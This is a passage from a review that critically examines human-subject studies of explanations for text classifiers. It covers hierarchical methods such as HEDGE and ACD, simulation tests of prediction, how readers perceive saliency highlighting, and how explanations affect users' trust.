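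HEDGE's lead over LIME is also weak evidence. If each review counts once, a difference of 0.04 on 100 reviews is four reviews. In the case most favourable to HEDGE, the two methods' results differed on only those four reviews, and HEDGE did better on all of them. If the methods were equally good, one of them would do better on all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, well above the usual significance threshold of 1/20. The evidence is weaker if the results differed on more reviews. If HEDGE did better on ten and LIME on six, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost half the time.

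LIME was also at a disadvantage because it scores single words, so a worker presumably saw one word from LIME and up to five from HEDGE. A reader learns more from five words, such as "not a bad film overall", than from "bad" alone, regardless of which method chose them. A fair comparison would have shown workers the same number of words from each method.

HEDGE's lead of 0.21 over ACD, with a margin of error of about 0.11 in each direction, is too large to put down to chance. Both methods are hierarchical, so the gap is not evidence in favour of hierarchies. ACD finished below five methods that only score single words, which is, if anything, evidence against them.

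HEDGE probably did well partly because the task resembled the method. HEDGE favours phrases that the classifier labels confidently on their own, and the workers judged which label a phrase suggested. A phrase that the LSTM confidently labels negative on its own will usually look negative to a person too. Leave-one-out has a similar advantage in deletion tests.

A task like this rewards plausible phrases even when they are unfaithful. Suppose an LSTM labels a favourable review negative because it has learned to associate "1970s" with bad films. A faithful explanation would highlight "1970s", but the worker would answer "N/A" and the explanation would lose a point. Another method might highlight "a little slow" from the same review, and the worker would guess correctly even though that phrase barely affected the LSTM's prediction. The second method would score higher without revealing the fault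 that an auditor needs to find.

The workers could also have done well without any explanation. The LSTM labelled 87% of reviews correctly, so someone who ignored the phrases, read each review and reported its true sentiment would score about 0.87. Workers who saw HEDGE's phrases scored 0.02 higher than that. The comparison is more striking for the other two models that Chen and colleagues tested.

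| Model | Model's accuracy | Workers' score with HEDGE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Convolutional network | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.97 | 0.75 |

With BERT, the workers matched the model on only three-quarters of the reviews, although reading the reviews and ignoring the phrases should have given a score above 0.9. Elsewhere the paper lists BERT's accuracy on this dataset as 0.93, which makes little difference here. The workers seem to have followed the instructions and answered from the phrases, which for BERT often suggested the wrong answer or no clear answer.

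Chen and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be harder to interpret. Another possible reason is that workers saw only a five-word phrase as the explanation, without its context. In the paper's cohesion test, which scatters the words of HEDGE's top phrase, BERT's confidence fell by 10 percentage points on long reviews, compared with 5 for the LSTM, and Chen and colleagues concluded that BERT relies more on context. The human evaluation may therefore put the models that combine words most at the greatest disadvantage, although these are the models that hierarchies are meant to explain. Showing workers the full tree for BERT would have been a good way to test this.

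### Topics and phrase lists

Yan and colleagues use the word "hierarchical" differently. Their classifier, HINT, marks important words, gives each sentence a topic and a sentiment, and then groups the sentences by topic, instead of merging words into longer and longer phrases. For a negative film review, it might show that the complaints about acting and plot outweigh the praise for the soundtrack. This could well be more useful for a long review than a tree with hundreds of blocks, but it explains only HINT's own decisions.

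Three evaluators, all with at least a master's degree in computer science, rated explanations of 100 texts on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared HINT with VMASK, which highlights words, and HAN, which shows the importance of words and sentences.

| Classifier | "Correctness" | "Faithfulness" | "Informativeness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 4.37 | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| VMASK | 4.13 | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| HAN | 3.89 | 3.92 | 3.79 |

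The ratings measure less than their column names suggest. Evaluators rated "correctness" by whether the explanation led them to the text's true label, so an explanation could score lower for accurately describing a model's mistake. They rated "faithfulness" by whether the explanation led them to the model's label, which a list of suitably positive or negative words would also do. HINT classifies 89% of film reviews correctly, so the two labels are the same for most of them. Evaluators rated "informativeness" by whether they could identify the main topic and a secondary one, and of the three explanations, only HINT's displays topics.

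The evaluators did not agree closely either. Their kappa was 0.37, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The differences of about 0.2 between HINT and VMASK are small given that much disagreement.

HAN's last place makes it harder to count this study in favour of hierarchies. HAN shows two levels, words and sentences, and it scored below VMASK's flat word highlights in every column. But the three systems are separate classifiers with separate ways of scoring words, so the results don't prove that HAN's extra level lowered its scores or that HINT came first because of its levels. Yan and colleagues also simplified the display for the evaluation, showing only the main topic and the one that contrasted with it most, to reduce the mental effort.

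Rajagopal and colleagues' SelfExplain classifier lists the phrases in a text that contributed most to its label, without arranging them in a tree. It also lists the phrases from the training data that it treats as most influential. Fourteen computer science graduate students judged explanations of 50 film-review sentences, comparing SelfExplain with word highlighting and with a method that retrieves influential training examples. SelfExplain did 32% better on adequately justifying the prediction and 29% better on being the easiest to understand, and it earned the highest ratings for trust.

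These results suggest that people like explanations made of phrases. But SelfExplain also uses a different scoring method from the word highlighting and adds phrases from the training data, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the phrases from the text itself.

In a small test in the same paper, three judges predicted the classifier's labels for 16 sentences, with and without explanations. The sentences were divided equally among correct positives, correct negatives, false positives and false negatives. Because the classifier was wrong on half of them, judges could not do well just by giving the true sentiment, unlike in the HEDGE study. With explanations, the judges' predictions improved by an average of 22%.

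That is encouraging, but three judges and 16 sentences give only 48 predictions in each condition. The paper doesn't specify whether the 22% means percentage points. If it does, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 42 points.

The explanations may also have revealed the answers, because the judges saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. One of the paper's examples is a sentence that calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but heart-warming, which the classifier labelled positive. From the sentence, it listed the phrases "corny", "schmaltzy" and "of heart", which would mislead most readers. From the training data, it listed phrases including "spell binding fun". A judge who saw those would guess "positive" without learning anything about how the classifier had handled the sentence. A sounder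 test would show judges explanations of some predictions and then ask them to guess others.

### Whether the results add up

Proponents can reply that readers should judge these studies together, because weak studies with consistent results can add up to good evidence. Each study is small, but they used several classifiers, several kinds of task and participants from different places, and the newest explanation came first nearly every time. People also ranked or rated the new explanations as more trustworthy in all three papers that included questions about trust. If the new explanations were no better than their rivals, the chance of all five papers favouring them would be 1 in 32 with a single rival in each, and lower with more rivals.

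That calculation assumes that each paper was equally likely to report the opposite result, but every team tested its own method, chose the task and the methods to compare it with, and had little reason to publish a loss. The results look much less consistent when a single method is followed across papers. ACD came first when its inventors tested it, lost to SOC when Jin and colleagues tested it, and finished seventh out of eight in the HEDGE study. If the layers themselves were what helped people, ACD should have kept its lead over the flat methods, although the HEDGE study did not show participants ACD's layers.

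The agreement on trust is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Jin and colleagues and Rajagopal and colleagues both say that they followed the procedure of the original ACD study, and so they repeated its weaknesses. Of the three comparisons, only the original tested a tree against flat scores for the same text, so the preference for trees over flat explanations rests on 11 students who each ranked the visualisations for three reviews.

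More recent work on hierarchies has not filled the gap. Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind HEDGE) tested their 2024 Poincaré method without human participants, as Ju and colleagues had done with theirs. Of the five papers with human studies, the number of participants in Jin and colleagues' is unknown. The other four involved at most 40 people in total, most of whom had studied computer science or machine learning. Content moderators or lawyers might find the same visualisations much harder to read.

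The reply does support the more modest conclusion that people with technical training seem to prefer explanations that include phrases to those that highlight only words, and may prefer phrase scores that show how words combine. Both preferences are useful to know when designing a display. The best evidence on whether the layers help anyone judge a text classifier is still the comparison between ACD and contextual decomposition in the model-choice task, which found no clear difference between the two with 33 judgements for each.

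## Do explanations help people predict what a text model will do?

Few human studies of hierarchical explanations have asked people to predict what a classifier would do. Larger, better-controlled prediction experiments have tested simpler explanations. None of them used a hierarchy, but they show how hard it is for any explanation to improve people's predictions.

### Prediction as a sign of understanding

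Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and says what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal adapted the counterfactual test by showing people an edited input and asking them to predict the new output, because people's own edits are harder to collect on a large scale. For example, a person might see "not bad" with its positive label and an explanation, then predict the model's label for "bad".

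Prediction is an attractive test because answers are right or wrong, regardless of whether people like the explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that, with some caveats, simulation (predicting a model's output) can test both whether an explanation is faithful and whether people can follow it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) go further and treat better prediction as a measure of faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

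The main objection to measuring understanding by prediction is that people can predict a model's outputs without knowing why it produces them. In the HEDGE study, for instance, workers could have scored well by reading each review and giving its true label. A person might also notice that a classifier usually labels long reviews negative, without knowing that it reacts to the word "but", which is more common in long reviews. Someone can also know which words matter but predict wrongly because they cannot work out the words' combined effect. Good experimental design can rule out some shortcuts, particularly giving the true label, but a correct prediction remains indirect evidence of understanding.

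### A before-and-after test with four controls

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. About half the predictions were about a neural network that labelled sentences from film reviews with 81% accuracy. The rest were about a network that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

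In each test, a student worked with one of five kinds of explanation. LIME showed five words or record fields with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the label very likely. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the label flipped. Prototype showed the known example most similar to the input. Composite combined all four. Prototype is itself a classifier, so students in that group were predicting the output of a slightly different model.

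In the forward test, students studied 16 examples showing the true label and the model's label. They then put the examples away and predicted the model's labels for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label, the model's label and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's label for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original input and then with one.

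Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls:

- **Separate test items.** Students never saw an explanation of the prediction they had to make. LIME, for instance, displays an estimate of the model's output, which would give the answer away.
- **An unexplained baseline.** The first round measured how well students could predict from examples alone.
- **Balance by correctness.** As in the later SelfExplain test, the model had mislabelled half the inputs, so a student who always gave the true label would score 50%.
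- **Forced answers.** Students had to predict every item. If they could skip some, a method that applied to only a few inputs could score well on those few.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) has annotators set aside any follow-up question that the explanation does not settle, and calculates precision only on the remaining questions. This score is a good check of whether an explanation's claims hold, but it doesn't measure how much the explanation helps someone who has to predict the model's answer to every question.

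Even with the four controls, the before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice, because every student had explanations in the second round. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have made this possible. Practice would probably raise scores, so the small gains on text may overstate the effect of the explanations.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. It combines the forward and counterfactual tests.

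| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Students started from 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on records. No method produced a significant gain on reviews, and only LIME did on records. One likely reason is that every record has the same fields, so a student who learns that education matters can use this for the next person, while a word that matters in one review may not appear in the next.

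Hase and Bansal also grouped the results by type of test, combining reviews and records. In this grouping, Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) but not in the forward test. The two groupings involve 20 comparisons, and about one of these would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if no explanation helped, so the Prototype result needs repeating.

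Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating on reviews, 4.78, but raised accuracy by only one point. In the counterfactual test on reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings therefore did not predict which explanations would help, although a weak link remains possible.

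### No effect or too little data

Hase and Bansal warn that their results should be read cautiously because the margins of error are wide. LIME's true effect on reviews could be anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, and even a gain of 8 points would be useful. The average of the five results for reviews, weighted by the number of predictions, is a gain of 1.8 points with a margin of about 5. That margin is somewhat too narrow because all the students judged the same reviews. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these kinds of explanations do not help much with text on average, although a modest benefit is still possible.

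The forward test may also have measured memory. Students could not look back at the 16 examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

An explanation that scores the words in a sentence gives no information about words later substituted into it, and more data would not solve this problem. In one counterfactual item, the network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the label to negative. Only 7 of 13 students predicted this after seeing explanations. LIME had listed all three original words with weights below 0.04, so a student could reasonably conclude that changing them would make little difference. But LIME had no weight for "devoid", and a hierarchical explanation of the original sentence would have the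 same limitation.

### When people see an explanation of the text they are tested on

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) found much larger effects with an easier task. Crowd workers saw a text with its 10 or 20 highest-scoring words highlighted and guessed how a small neural network had labelled that text. For film reviews, 445 workers made 8,100 guesses. They were right 52% of the time when the highlighted words were random, 85% with LIME and 87% with leave-one-out. For newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, the figures were 62%, 76% and 74%.

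The workers clearly used the highlights. On positive reviews that the network had wrongly called negative, they guessed the network's answer correctly 36% of the time with 10 random highlights and 78% of the time with 10 leave-one-out highlights. Reporting the review's true sentiment would have been wrong every time. In another experiment, Nguyen replaced some of the top ten words, chosen by a gradient method, with random ones. Replacing two lowered the workers' accuracy from 86% to 80%, and replacing eight lowered it to 65%.

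These results show that people can work out a label from words chosen because they support it, but not that the workers could have predicted the network's label for another review, which Hase and Bansal tested. Comparing against random highlights also makes the benefit look larger than it was. The network had labelled about 62% of the tested reviews correctly, so a worker who ignored the highlights and gave the true sentiment would have scored about 62%, 10 points more than the workers who saw random highlights.

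The highlights sometimes failed to help workers predict the network's label when it had learned an odd association. The network associated the names "quentin" and "clint" with praise, and most workers who saw them highlighted in a negative review guessed its label wrongly. The highlights showed the words behind the mistake, but workers could not tell which label those words supported. This is a serious problem for an audit, which is meant to find such associations.

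Nguyen also compared the workers' accuracy with deletion-test scores. For film reviews, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the network labelled the review positive or negative and whether that label was right. For one group of newsgroup messages, the correlation was slightly negative. A high deletion score is therefore weak evidence that people can use an explanation.

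### Editing a text to change the output

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) added a task close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test. Its 173 crowd workers worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People can do this with only about 60% accuracy, while the BERT classifier reached 89.8%, so workers could not predict the classifier's outputs well by judging the reviews themselves.

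For each review, a worker first guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence by editing the text without changing what the review said about the stay. The label and confidence updated as the worker typed. Workers saw explanations for the 20 training reviews but not for the 10 test reviews. Each test review followed two training reviews so that workers had less to remember.

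The table shows the results for BERT. The linear copy is a simple model, trained to imitate BERT, that gives each word a fixed weight. The last two columns show how much the workers' edits lowered BERT's confidence, in percentage points.

| Explanation in training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
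| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Word weights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Word weights plus lists of top words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved workers' guesses. Integrated gradients helped them edit reviews while the highlights were visible, but the benefit mostly disappeared in the test. The clearest lasting gain came from lists of the 20 words that the linear copy associated most strongly with each label. Workers who had seen the lists changed BERT's label on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for workers who had seen no explanations.

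Those workers had learned something useful about BERT, yet they guessed its labels no better than anyone else. A forward test can therefore miss such knowledge, which is a reason for caution about Hase and Bansal's result for text. But the editing task also favoured the lists, since a list of words that sway the classifier is close to a set of instructions for changing its output.

Arora and colleagues ran the same experiment on a linear classifier and showed workers its actual word weights, which are a completely faithful explanation because the classifier only adds them up. Workers guessed correctly 54.5% of the time with the weights and 53.1% without them. Since the explanation was faithful, workers must have had trouble remembering the weights or adding them up.

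Workers who saw LIME's highlights tended to follow them but got no benefit from them. In 67% of cases, the first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with about 20% if they had chosen at random. A benefit was hard to show because workers without explanations could also try edits and see the results. Auditors can often do the same, so an explanation is useful to them only if it adds something to running the classifier on edited texts.

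### Language models that explain their own answers

Recent prediction studies use language models that explain their answers in prose. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a test with both human and model predictors. The 28 human volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, released in 2023. They then predicted its answer to an altered question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might be changed to ask about a sports car.

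The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest and uneven. It amounts to about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the altered question. They sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

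The language models that made the same kind of prediction seemed to gain far more from explanations, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models could decline to answer, and the researchers counted that as an error, a problem Hase and Bansal avoid by requiring an answer to every question. In one condition, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy from 60% to 82% because it attempted 95% of the questions instead of 67%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 89% to 86%. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, even though there were just two possible answers. This is another reason to be careful about replacing people with language models in these tests.

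Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors, on a larger scale. They tested explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Because a high starting score leaves little room to improve, they report the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

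This ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's volunteers achieved about 5%, though on a different task. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

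Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer. They take this as evidence that the models have some knowledge of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, argues that such explanations can be coherent but misleading. It adds that a model may give different answers and explanations each time it runs, so a single run should not be used to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues used only one output per input.

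In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared prose explanations with attribution scores in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, again with a model as the only predictor. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions on the same passages, with or without an explanation of the first answer. Hong and Roth turned the attribution scores into sentences such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'". The table shows how much the explanations changed the percentage of exactly correct predictions across the three models.

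| Explanation of the first answer | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| That sentence and its top word | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Larger pieces of text clearly helped more than single words. For the Llama model, the highest-scoring sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points and a random sentence by only 4.5, so the scores were informative. But the prompts printed in the paper give GPT-5-mini the two questions and the first answer without the passage. A quoted sentence could therefore help by supplying facts needed for the second question, even if it revealed nothing about how the model works. Llama's reasoning has a similar problem, since it also improved predictions about the other two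 models by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters of its benefit for Llama itself. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from the highest-scoring sentence fell to 3.9 points.

### What these results imply for hierarchies

The closest thing to a hierarchy in these studies is a sentence paired with its top word. Adding the word lowered the gain for all three models, but the predictor was a language model reading prose, so the result is weak evidence about people looking at a hierarchical visualisation.

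A hierarchy is most likely to help in a counterfactual test, because it shows how parts of a text score on their own. The invented classifier gives "not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and the table shows what a reader would predict after three edits. With flat scores, the reader subtracts the deleted words' scores from 0.9, while with the hierarchy, the reader adds the score of the remaining text to 0.5, the probability for an empty text.

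| Edit to "not bad" | Real output | From leave-one-out | From Shapley values | From the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Delete "bad" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Delete both | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the hierarchy gives the right answer every time. Leave-one-out gives an impossible probability when both words are removed, and Shapley values give the wrong label when either word is removed alone. This supports the proponents' argument that readers need scores for groups of words as well as for single words.

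However, the example is as favourable as possible, because a two-word text has only four versions and the hierarchy contains the output for all of them. A tree for a longer review scores only a tiny fraction of the possible groups of words. The tree also cannot show what would happen if someone replaced "bad" with "terrible". Readers usually see colours instead of numbers.

Film reviews may also be poorly suited to showing a benefit. Nguyen notes that single words are often enough to predict the label in sentiment and topic classification, and expects single-word explanations to do worse on tasks where one word is not enough. The weak results for LIME on ordinary film reviews therefore do not show that a hierarchy would fail on texts where the label depends on combinations of words.

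Hierarchies are likely to help less in forward tests. To predict how the classifier will label a new review, a reader has to turn several trees into a general rule, such as "this classifier reverses criticism after 'not'". In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the explanation with the clearest lasting benefit was already general, consisting of lists of words that applied to every review.

Extra layers also take effort to read. Narayanan and colleagues asked people to check whether recommendations for imaginary aliens followed from written rules. People took longer to respond when the rules were longer, and when they introduced more new concepts. They also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept for the next. A hierarchy is more like the several simple lines, since each block builds on the blocks below it. Splitting a complicated relationship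 into small steps may therefore not make it easier to follow, though the comparison is only suggestive because the experiment used rules instead of coloured text.

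## Do readers take from a highlighted text what the scores say?

The "not bad" predictions assumed that a reader could work out each block's score from its colour. Experiments with ordinary word highlighting have tested a less demanding assumption, that people judge a word's importance to a model by its colour alone. In these experiments, colour was the main influence on people's judgements but not the only one.

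### Equal colours, unequal ratings

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short English review sentences each. Shades of red indicated how much each word had supposedly mattered to a sentiment model. Workers rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. The scores behind the shading were random and differed for each worker, so a word's colour was unrelated to its length or meaning. Someone who read only the colours would give two equally red words the same rating, on average.

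Individual ratings can't be judged right or wrong, because there is no correct answer to whether medium pink means 3 or 4. The researchers instead fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to estimate how they changed with each feature of a word, holding the other features, including colour, constant.

They then repeated the experiment twice, once with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and once with 60 new workers and real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews. The table shows the features that affected ratings in at least two of the three experiments, along with sentiment.

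| Feature | Effect in the first experiment | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer word | Higher up to about 8 letters, then lower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Longer sentence | Lower | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later in the session | Higher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paler than the sentence's other words | Lower | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strongly positive or negative word | Higher | Yes | Not tested | No |

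Colour had by far the largest effect. The paper gives the other effects on the statistical model's scale, which doesn't convert directly into points on the 1-to-7 scale, so it is hard to judge how often they would seriously mislead someone. The last column is also based on less data, because only 3,000 of that experiment's ratings were for ordinary highlighting. The experiment may have been too small to detect some of the effects marked "no" in that column.

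Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words seem more important because they cover a larger coloured area. The workers' comments help explain some other effects. One worker gave a word a 3 because it had the third-darkest shade in the sentence. Another gave a red full stop a 3, unable to see why a full stop would matter.

The second comment is worrying for audits, where the most important words to notice are often ones the classifier should not rely on. A reader who discounts highlighted words that make no sense could miss a fault like the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", even if the explanation is faithful.

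### Bars and corrected colours

The experiment with real scores also tested two other displays. One replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word's bar the same space. This removed the effect of word length, which supports the idea that coloured area caused it. The researchers also expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to stop people judging words relative to each other, but a word's rank in its sentence still had an effect.

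The other display kept the colours but adjusted them, using the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. Ratings no longer drifted over the session, but word length now distorted them in a different way. Neither display removed most of the other effects. Unlike bars, adjusted colours can also show two words with equal scores in different shades, which will mislead a reader who compares the shades carefully.

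### The pull of neighbouring words

A word's neighbours can also change how important it seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, give the example of "New York", where the colour of "New" might affect how a reader judges "York". They asked 100 crowd workers to rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences, which a model had supposedly classified as fact or non-fact. Of these workers, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores. Word length affected the ratings in both groups, and has now done so in all five experiments.

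With random scores, readers rated a word closer to the importance of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase, such as "ice hockey". Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important beside a dark neighbour. With SHAP scores, the word on the right influenced ratings within phrases. It moved ratings of faint words towards its own importance and ratings of moderately coloured words away from it.

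These effects were much less clear than the effect of a word's own colour. With random scores, three of the four kinds of neighbour had a significant effect, but two were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049). The direction of the effects also changed with the type of score, so the study is reasonable evidence that neighbours matter but a poor guide to how they will affect a particular word. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as a proof of existence.

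They also question whether explanations should continue to show scores word by word, which supports showing scores for phrases. One worker in the earlier study similarly complained that "it" means nothing outside the phrase "care of it".

### What this predicts for hierarchies

No study has repeated these measurements on a hierarchical picture, so the predictions here are inferences. Hierarchies may help in the rows where "not bad" forms a single block, because both words have the same colour and neither can make the other look more or less important. But the block's neighbours could still affect how important it looks, and it now has them above and below as well as on both sides.

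Phrases vary in length much more than words do, so readers may misjudge the importance of long blocks relative to short ones. The direction of the error is hard to predict because, in the first experiment, perceived importance rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell, and even a short phrase like "not a bad" has nine characters, counting the spaces.

Repetition could cause more distortion. Suppose a HEDGE picture of a 20-word review repeats the whole review in each of its 20 rows. If the first cut separates a single word from the rest, that word has its own block in 19 rows, while the last two words to separate have their own blocks in only one. HEDGE cuts first where words interact least, so a word that has little to do with the rest of the review could cover 19 times as much area in its own colour as "not" or "bad".

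Hierarchies also use colour to show both the direction and the size of a score, while Schuff and colleagues' highlighting used shades of a single colour. HEDGE scores "not" at −0.2 and "bad" at −0.8, so "not" would appear as a pale block next to a dark one. Some workers seemed to treat very pale words and apparently uncoloured words as different categories, although their scores differed only slightly. A reader might conclude that "not" hardly mattered, even though it reverses the verdict. If people judge shades relative to each other, adding dark phrase blocks could also make each individual word look less important than it would in a flat explanation.

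### When people prefer the less useful explanation

Even readers who interpret a picture correctly may learn little from it, and asking them whether it helped is a poor way to find out. Readers' ratings were a poor guide to how much explanations helped in Hase and Bansal's study, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found a case where people gave higher ratings to the explanations that helped them less.

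The experiments used a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage, and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 65 people saw its advice and explanations and made their own decisions about the food.

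| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding about food: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding about food: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding about food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred them, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes when shown similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people accepted the advice without checking it. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

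The first row is also evidence against treating prediction as the best test of an explanation. People predicted equally well with either explanation, although one was much better for catching errors. But this prediction task was weaker than Hase and Bansal's, because people saw an explanation of the same answer they had to predict. The experiments also used photographs of food, so they show that results for prediction and error-catching can differ, but not that they will differ with text.

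A 2024 comparison of explanation methods for a film-review classifier found a similar mismatch. Forty-two people labelled reviews as positive or negative, with and without hints from four methods. The researchers judged Anchors, which gives short rules, the most useful because it reduced response times the most. But only 1 of 39 people chose its explanation as the most trustworthy, while 27 chose words from a simple model that imitated the classifier across all reviews. The comments suggest that people wanted words that made sense. Neither measure shows whether anyone understood the classifier, since a hint can speed up labelling just by pointing to the most opinionated words.

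### Truthful and random highlights

Higher trust is a good result only if the model is accurate, because people who trust a classifier more will accept more of its labels, including the wrong ones. A good explanation should therefore increase the difference in trust between good and bad models, which a study of one model's correct predictions cannot measure.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked participants to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label the same tweets again with a classifier's verdicts in view. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced its verdict highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The random highlights were a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but contains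 no information about the model. The table shows the average trust that the 286 valid participants reported on a 5-point scale.

| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Truthful highlights never raised trust. The difference in trust between the best and worst classifiers was 0.8 points with truthful highlights, 0.7 with random ones and 1.0 with none, so highlights did not help people tell a good classifier from a bad one. The highlights had little to add here because people had just labelled the tweets and could see how often the classifier disagreed with them. When the classifier was 97% accurate, people trusted truthful and random highlights equally, so a high trust rating would not show that an explanation was faithful. When it was 76% accurate, they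 trusted random highlights less than truthful ones.

People's behaviour differed from what they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often someone changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases with truthful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. This classifier made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to be misled. If the groups were equal in size, these percentages represent roughly 11, 5 and 2 people. With the 76% classifier, the three figures were almost the same. The result is therefore tentative, but it suggests that a faithful explanation can make a wrong label more persuasive.

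### Highlights on language-model answers

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *HoT*, which tested highlights in the answers of large language models. The models marked the key facts in a question and the places in their answers that used those facts. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes per answer to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

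| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
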